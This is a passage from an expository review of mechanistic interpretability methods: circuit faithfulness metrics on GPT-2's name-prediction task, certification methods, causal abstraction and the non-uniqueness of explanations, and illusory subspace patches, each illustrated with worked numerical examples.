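Backup heads also make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. If a model has two circuits that can each do the whole task, either one alone can get a perfect faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model, then compared how the two performed. The results were similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, such as the name movers. But a search for the sets that would make the results differ most found some that left the logit differences 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. A smaller circuit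 without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, so faithfulness was no basis for choosing between them.

### Prompts that repeat both names

If the model finds the answer by dropping repeated names, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary before the part where John gives away the drink. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Repetition affects the answer, as the proposed circuit implies, but the model was still right in most cases where dropping repeated names would leave no answer.

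In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the isolated circuit on such prompts as well. Their DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" before the last sentence, and their TripleIO prompts also insert "Mary sat on a bench". The table gives the average logit difference between the right and wrong names over 200 prompts of each type.

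| Prompt | What the stated algorithm outputs | Whole model | Isolated circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mary | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| DoubleIO | Nothing, since it drops both names | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| TripleIO | Nothing, or John if it drops only the most frequent name | 1.23 | 3.17 |

On the TripleIO prompts, the model's odds in favour of the right name fall to about 3 to 1, while the circuit's are still about 24 to 1, and the circuit's faithfulness score is 259%. The algorithm therefore describes neither the model nor the circuit that supposedly implements it.

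Nainani and colleagues attribute the circuit's success to the way researchers isolate it. On the original prompts, only the second "John" matters for detecting a repeated name. The circuit therefore includes connections from that word to the duplicate-token heads, and the knockout replaces the other words' input to those heads with averages. In a DoubleIO prompt, "Mary" also occurs twice, but because of this choice of connections, the isolated circuit detects only the repeated "John", suppresses it and outputs "Mary".

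In the full model, which lacks this help, one S-inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, the same head gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". Restoring the connections from the second "Mary" adds 10 connections to the circuit's original 110, and the circuit for TripleIO prompts includes another 10 for the third "Mary". Each enlarged circuit keeps a little under 80% of the full model's logit difference on the type of prompt it was enlarged to handle.

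Since these circuits use the same 26 heads, Nainani and colleagues conclude that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well. That seems fair as a claim about which heads matter. But the algorithm did not generalise, and someone would need it to predict the model's answer to a new prompt.

The original prompts could not have shown this, because the repeated name in them always belongs to the person giving something away. "Drop the repeated name" and "drop the giver" therefore always lead to the same answer, just as x1 always equalled x2 in the two-unit network. The new prompts separate the two rules, and the model follows neither exactly. A model that only dropped the repeated name would have no reason to prefer Mary in a DoubleIO prompt, and extra mentions of Mary would make no difference to one that only dropped the giver. The model also does better when the right name comes first,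 and one of the previous-token heads attends mainly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues leave it to future work to explain more fully how the model chooses a name.

### How the knockout changes the score

Even on the original prompts, the 87% depends on how the researcher does the knockout. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several reasonable ways. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, used activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, and ablated at every word instead of only where the circuit specifies. The scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates specific connections at specific words, gave a median score well above 100%.

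The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. When Miller and colleagues calculated scores for individual prompts, a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

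Some of these choices follow from the hypothesis. A test of a circuit made of connections should ablate connections. Others depend on what the researcher wants to explain. Mean ablation replaces activations with their average over similar sentences, which preserves whatever those sentences share, including the information that a name should come next. The circuit then only has to determine which of two names is correct. Zero ablation removes the shared information too, so the circuit must also determine that a name is needed.

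Miller and colleagues confirmed this point on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. That connection belongs in the circuit if the knockout replaces activations with zeros, but not if it replaces them with activations from other inputs. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the knockout.

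The model may also use different mechanisms for different prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding which earlier signals make a head attend where it does. GPT-2's circuits clustered by the order of the names, while those of a small Pythia model clustered more by wording. In different clusters, the same heads received different signals for identifying the right name. A single circuit for the whole task may be an average of several mechanisms, which would help explain why Miller and colleagues found consistently higher faithfulness for one order of names than for the other.

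### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on about 1 in 100 of the original prompts, so a rule that always outputs the right name would agree with the model about 99% of the time without explaining any of its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores circuits separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

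Under mean ablation, the original circuit matched the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15% of those it got wrong. Circuits from automatic searches reproduced at most 42% of the mistakes, even though some searches aimed to match the model's full output, including where it was wrong. The model often makes mistakes by a small margin, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. But the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes with correct answers that had equally small margins.

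The results also depend on the type of knockout. When the knockout used activations from single sentences instead of averages, the original circuit reproduced 41% of the mistakes, but its agreement on the other prompts fell to 91%.

Adding back some of the omitted computation worked better. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads at particular words that helped reproduce the mistakes, and added 63 of these head-and-word pairs to the circuit. On new sentences, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The original circuit left out much of what makes the model fail, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it to diagnose errors.

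### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) kept every head in their models but simplified the information that heads use to decide where to attend. They trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. The models were nearly perfect on bracket arrangements that did not occur in training and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

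An attention head finds the correct bracket by comparing a query, which is a list of numbers for the current position, with a key, which is a similar list for each earlier position. Friedman and colleagues kept only the directions along which these lists varied most. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from those of the original, which was still nearly always right.

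The main directions captured coarse properties, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. Those may be enough for simple sequences, but the original model also used finer distinctions that contributed little to the overall variation. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would underestimate what the original could do, which is a particularly bad mistake when testing whether a model has a dangerous ability.

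Another simplification had the opposite effect. When Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its best match, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deep nesting. Its performance was therefore an overestimate of how well the original generalises, much as the isolated name circuit's was on TripleIO prompts.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. Simplified versions matched the original models less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when predicting names that had already occurred in the function. For one head that seems to copy such names, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. They found no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket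 comes next. All the models were small. The researchers also simplified only one component at a time, and simplifying a whole circuit could have larger effects.

### Confidence intervals for a stated test

Two methods from 2026 offer guarantees for parts of this process. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with the uncertainty that comes from running a limited number of experiments. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs X and a distribution of interventions I. The estimand is the average score over both,

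θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where each score Y lies between 0 and 1. If the researcher fixes the number of experiments n in advance, then with 95% confidence the observed average is within √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)) of θ. For n = 2,000 this margin is 0.03.

Researchers often watch the results come in and stop when the score looks good, which makes such an interval too optimistic. Asiaee constructs intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. The simplest kind has a margin of 0.07 after 2,000 experiments. A narrower kind uses the fact that the scores vary little, and has a margin of about 0.005 on the name task. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions they expect to fail, as long as they give those cases correspondingly less weight in the average.

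For the name task, Asiaee ran GPT-2 on sentences with altered names and replaced some heads' activations with those from the original sentences. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads all recovered about 96% or 97% of the original behaviour. It took only 110 experiments to certify that the smallest circuit, made up of the three name movers, recovered at least 90%.

This result is less impressive than it looks because the name movers act last, after earlier heads have determined which name to suppress. Copying the name movers' activations therefore mostly copies the answer, so the certificate can be correct even if most of the algorithm remains unexplained. Asiaee also caps the score at 1, so a circuit that overshoots, as the isolated one did on TripleIO prompts, would count as a full success.

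The guarantee covers only the inputs and interventions that the researcher declared. Asiaee took a network that recognizes handwritten digits and tested a simplified version that kept half the units of one layer. The test replaced the values of randomly chosen units with their values from another image. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Similarly, a guarantee for the original name prompts would not cover DoubleIO prompts. Asiaee says the method solves estimation but not identification, since a precise score does not establish that the explanation has the right causal structure.

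### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

An automatic search may find a different circuit after a small change to the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running the search 1,000 times on random subsets of the prompts, dropping each prompt with probability p. The method includes a connection in the circuit if more than a share τ of the searches include it, and excludes it if more than τ exclude it. It labels the rest undecided and also leaves them out of the final circuit.

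With 99.9% confidence, the decisions it does make would survive any r additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, where r is the whole-number part of

ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p.

For the name task, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts with p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9. Each search then runs on only about five prompts, and the formula gives 9.96, so r is 9. The certified circuit needed 13% of the model's connections to answer every test prompt correctly, while the circuit from an ordinary search needed 30%.

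This guards against a circuit that depends on a few peculiar prompts. But it also means that adding nine DoubleIO prompts to the hundred would not reverse any certified decision, even though such prompts revealed that the original circuit lacked some connections. The guarantee doesn't cover a dataset made up entirely of new kinds of prompts.

Anani and colleagues did test their circuits on such data, and report that they generalise better than ordinary ones. But they scored the circuits against the right answer rather than the model's answer. On a harder version of the name task with distracting clauses, the model was right 79% of the time and the certified circuit 91%. So the circuit must have been right and the model wrong on at least 12% of the prompts. Those disagreements are a fault in an explanation of the model, even though they would be an improvement in a replacement for it.

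The difference is much larger for images. On photographs selected to fool image classifiers, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. But Anani and colleagues built each circuit from pictures of one kind of object and tested it only on pictures of that object, so a circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would get a perfect score on crocodiles. A better test of whether the stable connections explain the model's behaviour would be to measure the circuits' agreement with the model separately on the model's correct and incorrect outputs, as Zhang and colleagues did.

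## Counting the explanations of a network that computes XOR

The tests of the name-prediction circuit mostly compared final answers. A stricter test also checks the intermediate steps of the proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm stores which name occurred twice. Changing that stored value should then affect the algorithm's answer in the same way that changing the corresponding activations affects the network's answer. A causal abstraction is a mapping from a network to a simpler algorithm under which interventions on the two have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats patching, ablation, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders as special cases of this idea.

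Two papers from 2025 show that a great many explanations can pass even a test this strict. One counted the explanations of networks small enough to search almost completely. The other proved that almost any algorithm passes if the mapping is flexible enough.

### A swap worked by hand

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with a network that computes AND. It takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. With rounded weights, it computes

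h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

score = h1 + h2 − 1.8

and answers "true" if the score is positive. The proposed algorithm stores p in a variable V1 and q in a variable V2, and then outputs V1 AND V2. Since h1 depends mostly on p, we might guess that h1 is where the network keeps V1.

An interchange intervention tests this guess by copying an activation from a source input into a base input (activation patching). Let the base be p = 0, q = 1 and the source be p = 1, q = 1. In the algorithm, copying V1 from the source makes both variables 1, so the answer becomes "true". In the network, copying h1 gives a score of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still "false" and the guess was wrong.

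Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the two answers agree. If n is the number of possible inputs, then

IIA = (number of base–source pairs with matching answers) / n²

Here n is 4, so there are 16 pairs. Copying h1 gives the right answer in 15 of them, all but the pair above, so the IIA is 94%.

The network does keep p and q separate, but not in individual neurons. Rotating the activations by 20 degrees gives

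y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2 = p

y2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2 = q

If we copy y1 from the source and rotate back, the activations become h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. The score is then 0.08 and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts. All 16 swaps now match its predictions.

### Learning the rotation

In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The method multiplies the base and source activations by a rotation matrix R, copies the first k entries from the source to the base, and rotates the result back. It adjusts R to minimise

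−Σ log p(y | base, source)

where y is the proposed algorithm's answer after the same swap and p is the probability that the patched network assigns to it. The network's weights stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method so that training also chooses k, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

In the AND network, a direction can differ from the correct one by up to about 3 degrees on one side or 6 degrees on the other and still pass all 16 swaps. But only about 5% of all directions pass, so the test rules out most wrong ones.

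An explanation can also leave open what its variable represents. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs from it by a single word. They proposed an algorithm with a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal", and DAS found a subspace for that variable with an IIA of 100%. But the subspace consisted of two parts that represented the two words separately. The perfect score alone could not show whether the network had already worked out the relation or had only stored the words.

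In a second task, the network had to determine whether two pairs of objects were either both matching or both non-matching. The score was again perfect, but this time the researchers could not split the subspaces into parts representing the individual objects. This is better evidence that the network had computed the relation itself.

### Every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to list all its circuits and try a very large number of mappings.

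The researchers first looked for circuits by running each subset of the network's neurons and connections on its own, with everything else deleted. In one trained network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. The researchers then tried to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, by choosing a cutoff and counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. A description of a circuit was valid if every gate was consistent with its neuron's activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid descriptions in total, an average of 535.8 each.

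The second search started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. The researchers looked for groups of neurons that could play the role of each intermediate gate. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

The 45,543 descriptions only had to fit activations from ordinary runs, after an intervention had shown that the circuit was sufficient. The 159 mappings, by contrast, passed tests that swapped the variables themselves. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so the formula for IIA covers 16 input pairs for each variable.

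The totals also overstate how much some of the explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 descriptions of one circuit in a similar network. In half of them, one first-layer neuron is labeled NAND (true unless both inputs are 1) and another NOR (true only if both are 0), and in the other half the labels are reversed. Both labelings fit because each neuron's activation is low when both inputs are 1, high when both are 0, and in between otherwise. If activations above a cutoff count as true, the neuron computes NAND when the cutoff is below the in-between values and NOR when it is above them. Describing the neuron's activation as decreasing with the number of inputs that are 1 would avoid having to choose between the labels.

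In the same network, the researchers tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length, and four had perfect mappings. These four amount to two algorithms, because they form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. The first pair is "not both, and at least one" and "neither both nor none". The second pair includes an extra check that can't change the answer on an ordinary input.

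Some of the explanations differ by more than relabelling. For the first formula, either of two neurons can represent "at least one input is 1", and both choices have a perfect IIA, so IIA doesn't determine which neuron to edit.

### Wider networks, more tasks and handwritten digits

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figure is an undercount because the researchers only searched circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit description.

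The researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then did not change significantly. This is encouraging for language models, which learn an enormous number of tasks, but the experiment was far too small to show how the effect of learning many tasks balances against the effect of network size.

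Networks trained to a lower error had somewhat fewer algorithms that fitted, but usually still more than one. Adding noise to the inputs during training reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but the average number of descriptions rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST images. It had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and a single output. They searched only the narrow final part and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its behaviour.

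Each of these circuits, joined to the complete first part, gives a circuit for the whole network, so the problem also occurs with real images and when the searched part belongs to a larger network. The result doesn't show how many alternatives there are among the 128-neuron layers, where the network probably does most of the digit recognition. The researchers also counted only circuits here and did not look for competing algorithms.

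### Any algorithm, given a free enough map

DAS uses a rotation to get from activations to variables. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and a network might store its variables in a more complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map, which translates activations into variables and back, can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then has a perfect alignment with every network that meets five conditions:

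- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
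- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. The researchers prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in principle for a model with a large vocabulary, but seems to hold in practice.

The AND network shows why the theorem is true. One odd algorithm for AND first computes E, which is 1 if p and q are equal, and then outputs E AND p. This gives the right answer for all four inputs, although the network never compares p with q.

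Each ordinary run produces a different point (h1, h2). Suppose the alignment map gives every point a code of two numbers, e and r, chosen so that either number alone identifies the run. Copying e from one run into another then creates 12 codes that never occur in an ordinary run. The map has to translate each of these back into activations, and we are still free to choose which ones. For each new code, we can work out what the algorithm would output after that swap and pick an unused point where the network gives the same output. If the algorithm outputs "true", for instance, any unused point with h1 + h2 above 1.8 will do.

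The odd algorithm now passes all 16 swaps, but only because we wrote its answers into the map. The proof uses the same method one layer at a time. An unused point is always available because there are only countably many codes to translate, while uncountably many activation settings produce each answer.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

A proof that such a map exists doesn't guarantee training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the name-prediction task. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names occurred in the order ABAB or ABBA.

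With this flexible map, IIA was essentially perfect for models of every size with random weights. These models had not learned English or how to predict a name. The map also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task. IIA can still be high because it counts answers after a swap, and the map can produce those answers itself.

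In a separate test on small networks that compare pairs of objects, the flexible map scored over 80% before any training. When the map was limited to a rotation, scores for the intermediate comparisons dropped in the last of three layers, which suggested that the information was no longer available there in a simple form. The flexible map scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so the drop no longer appeared.

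One algorithm, whose only variable was a copy of the first object, stayed at about 50% under every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the activations did contain the object's identity but the map was too small to use it. In practice, researchers with limited computing power can't align every algorithm with every network. But if a failure could be due to the size of the map, it is not much evidence against the algorithm.

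### Linearity as an identifying assumption

Limiting the map to linear functions rules out the trick with the odd algorithm, because a linear map can't contain a table of exceptions. If two swaps change the inputs by the same amount, they must also change the AND network's score by the same amount.

If the base is p = 1, q = 0 and the source is p = 0, q = 0, then E = 1 in the source. After the swap the odd algorithm outputs "true", so the network's score has to rise from −0.52 to above zero. If the base is p = 1, q = 1 and the source is p = 0, q = 1, then E = 0 in the source, so the output must become "false" and the score has to fall from 0.08. In both cases the only difference between the source and the base is that p is lower by 1 in the source. The same shift can't both raise and lower the score, so no linear map aligns the odd algorithm with this network.

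Linearity is an identifying assumption, like the assumption that rain doesn't affect demand for a crop, and if linearity is false, the conclusion can be wrong. A network that used E but stored it in a curved pattern would fail the linear test for E.

Some networks store information nonlinearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks recorded a symbol's position using the size of a vector as well as its direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no case in which a causal variable had a nonlinear representation in a pretrained language model. They also suggest favouring linear maps because later parts of a network can easily read out information that is stored linearly. This makes it plausible to assume that language models store information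 linearly, but researchers who have mostly searched with linear maps would have found few exceptions.

Sutter and colleagues found some evidence for linearity. As the 410-million-parameter model learned to predict names, the linear map's score rose roughly along with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map's score was nearly perfect from the start. This inclined them to trust the linear map, but they could not justify the preference formally. The linear map's score also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

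### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

A linear map can still produce a false match. Suppose one activation, g, is −1 in a sentence about a man and 1 in a sentence about a woman, and nothing later in the network uses g. Another activation, n, makes the next verb plural when n is positive. Both sentences have a singular subject, so n is −1 in each.

We can also describe the activations with the coordinates u = g and v = n − g. In the sentence about the man, u is −1 and v is 0. If we copy u = 1 from the other sentence and convert back to g and n, n becomes v + u = 1, and the verb turns plural. Copying u in the opposite direction makes n = −3, so the verb stays singular. The map has connected two unrelated activations, so the swaps falsely suggest that the network makes verbs plural after a female subject.

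Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found this in real models. They trained a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates to make gender control verb number in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Swaps on new sentences had a strong effect, although the model has no rule linking gender to verb number. They also proved that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the two groups of inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. A similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

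The second example, unlike the gender rule for English verbs, is an explanation that researchers had seriously proposed. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a model might do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations did not reveal a carry variable, but the slightly more flexible map did. Copying "no carry" from another sum into 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the carrying algorithm predicts. But removing the two directions identified by the map lowered accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Similar maps could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10.

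The small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model might compensate for the missing directions. But together with the maps for other amounts, it is good evidence that the model doesn't use this "carry variable" when it adds. Linearity rules out the lookup tables of the general theorem, but the network still may not use the pathway through which a swap takes effect.

### Whether the alternatives do any harm

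One response to these results is that having several explanations doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, noting that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. If a researcher only needs to predict or control a network's behaviour, any explanation that allows this may be good enough.

This works when the alternatives agree about the researcher's next step. The NAND and NOR labels are harmless if the researcher only wants to know how the neuron responds to inputs. But when two neurons can each stand for "at least one input is 1", the choice between them matters to a researcher who plans to remove one.

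The evidence from larger models is mixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the input statistics while keeping the task the same, and found that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits could not replace one another. So researchers can't assume that alternative circuits are harmless, but they can test this by intervening on each one.

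### Choosing the simplest explanation

Choosing the simplest explanation would eliminate the XOR formula with the unnecessary check, but it often leaves more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account of how a network works.

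Simplicity is a more useful criterion if it applies to the map as well as to the algorithm. "E AND p" is about as short as "p AND q", but its map needs a list of 12 exceptions, while the map for "p AND q" is a rotation by one angle. A rule that penalized the length of that list would reject "E AND p". It is hard to decide how much complexity a given amount of accuracy should justify. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it.

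Geiger, Harding and Icard defend simplicity by arguing that networks seem to learn compact solutions, so a short algorithm is more likely to predict what a network will do next. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but the name-prediction algorithm was also short, and it gave the wrong answer for prompts that repeated both names.

### Larger models

The XOR networks have a handful of neurons, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might disappear in large language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that it persists, because explanations were still not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

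*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) comes closest to repeating the exhaustive search on real models. In pretrained models from three families, it tested every subset of each group of neurons that a typical demonstration would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is more encouraging than the XOR results, at least for confident answers. But the search covered only the neurons in each group, so more alternatives could exist elsewhere in the model.

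The theorem about alignment maps applies to large networks too. A larger network has more room for an algorithm's variables, so it meets the fourth condition more easily.

### New names and new kinds of input

Geiger, Harding and Icard give the most direct reply to the theorem. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They accept that if any map is allowed, every such network implements every algorithm for its task, and that the map even shows how to control the network accordingly. But in their view, an algorithm the network implements is a good explanation only if it also predicts what the network will do in situations nobody has observed yet.

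One example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child has learned to compare one relation with another, they should also be able to do this with arrows in place of the faces. If they can't, the original test did not show that they had learned to compare relations.

An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this standard. When they trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, IIA was low. The map had memorised how to handle particular names instead of finding a general variable for their order. The perfect scores on untrained models came from new sentences with familiar names, so testing on randomly held-out examples would not have exposed the problem. The held-out inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that the proposed algorithm ignores.

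Passing even this test would not establish how the network works. The map that linked gender to verb number also succeeded on sentences outside its training set, because the two directions it connected were present in those sentences too. To learn whether a network uses a variable in ordinary runs, researchers also need to remove or hold fixed the pathway that the swap relies on, as with the supposed carry variable in Llama.

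## Patching a subspace that the model does not use

The map that linked gender to verb number had more freedom than a rotation, but even a patch along a single direction can mislead in the same way. The patch can change the model's answer through a pathway that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that has three hidden units.

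### A dormant pathway

The network takes a number x and multiplies it by the weights 1, 0 and 1 to get its hidden units. It then multiplies these by 0, 2 and 1 and adds up the results:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

The network therefore outputs whatever number it receives. Unit h3 passes the number to the output. Unit h1 also equals x, but the output does not depend on it. Unit h2 could change the output, but it is 0 for every input.

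A patch along a direction v of length 1 changes the activations only along v:

patched h = h + (v·h_source − v·h)·v

Suppose the source input is 3, the base input is 1 and v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Then v·h is 3/√2 for the source and 1/√2 for the base, so the patch adds (2/√2)·v = (1, 1, 0). The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2·1 + 1 = 3.

The patched output is the same as for an input of 3, even though h3 is still 1. The two inputs differ in h1, and because v combines h1 and h2, copying that difference along v also switches on h2. The matching output makes it seem that the network stores x along v.

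| What the patch copies from x = 3 into x = 1 | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (2, −1, 1) | −1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The whole hidden state | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |

The two diagonal directions span the same plane as h1 and h2. Copying along one raises the output by 2 and copying along the other lowers it by 2, so copying h1 and h2 in full has no effect.

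### A learned direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, using the name-prediction task. In the circuit for this task, the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers mostly encodes position, meaning whether to ignore the first name or the second. The MLP in the ninth layer lies between these two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

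The researchers used DAS to learn a direction in this MLP's activations, training it so that patching between sentences with opposite name orders would make the model prefer the wrong name. They also learned a direction in the residual stream, the running total after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100%, the two names' logits would be equal on average. A negative number means that the model favored the right name more strongly after the patch.

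| What the patch copies | Reduction in logit difference | Prompts where the wrong name wins |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

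The null space is the set of directions along which changing the activations has no effect on the next step. This MLP turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Part of the learned MLP direction lies in this space. Activations along that part differ strongly between the two name orders but, like h1 in the small network, have no effect on the next step. The rest of the direction is like h2, in that activations along it can affect the answer but differ much less. Without the null-space part, the patch loses most of its effect.

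Some later component reads every direction in the residual stream, so for this comparison the researchers used the directions that the three main name movers can't read. Removing the component along these directions made little difference. They also calculated which direction most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The learned residual direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with it, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads also write to the learned direction. This is much better evidence than the patch alone, because it connects the direction to the heads that produce the signal and to those that use it.

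The researchers tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the MLP result. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction, and its effect was stronger. Such directions therefore don't depend on anything the MLP learned.

Makelov and colleagues expect such subspaces to be common. When two components communicate through the residual stream, every MLP between them also receives the signal. Some direction in the MLP's activations will probably reflect the signal, and another will be able to write to it, so a mixture of the two can make a patch succeed. They therefore recommend looking for variables at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, through which all later computation at a given word must pass.

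### Changing facts

In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) tested 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they learned a direction to patch that was meant to change the model's answer, in this case from "Paris" to "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. These patches often worked, but they failed without their null-space part, and copying all of the MLP's activations had almost no effect.

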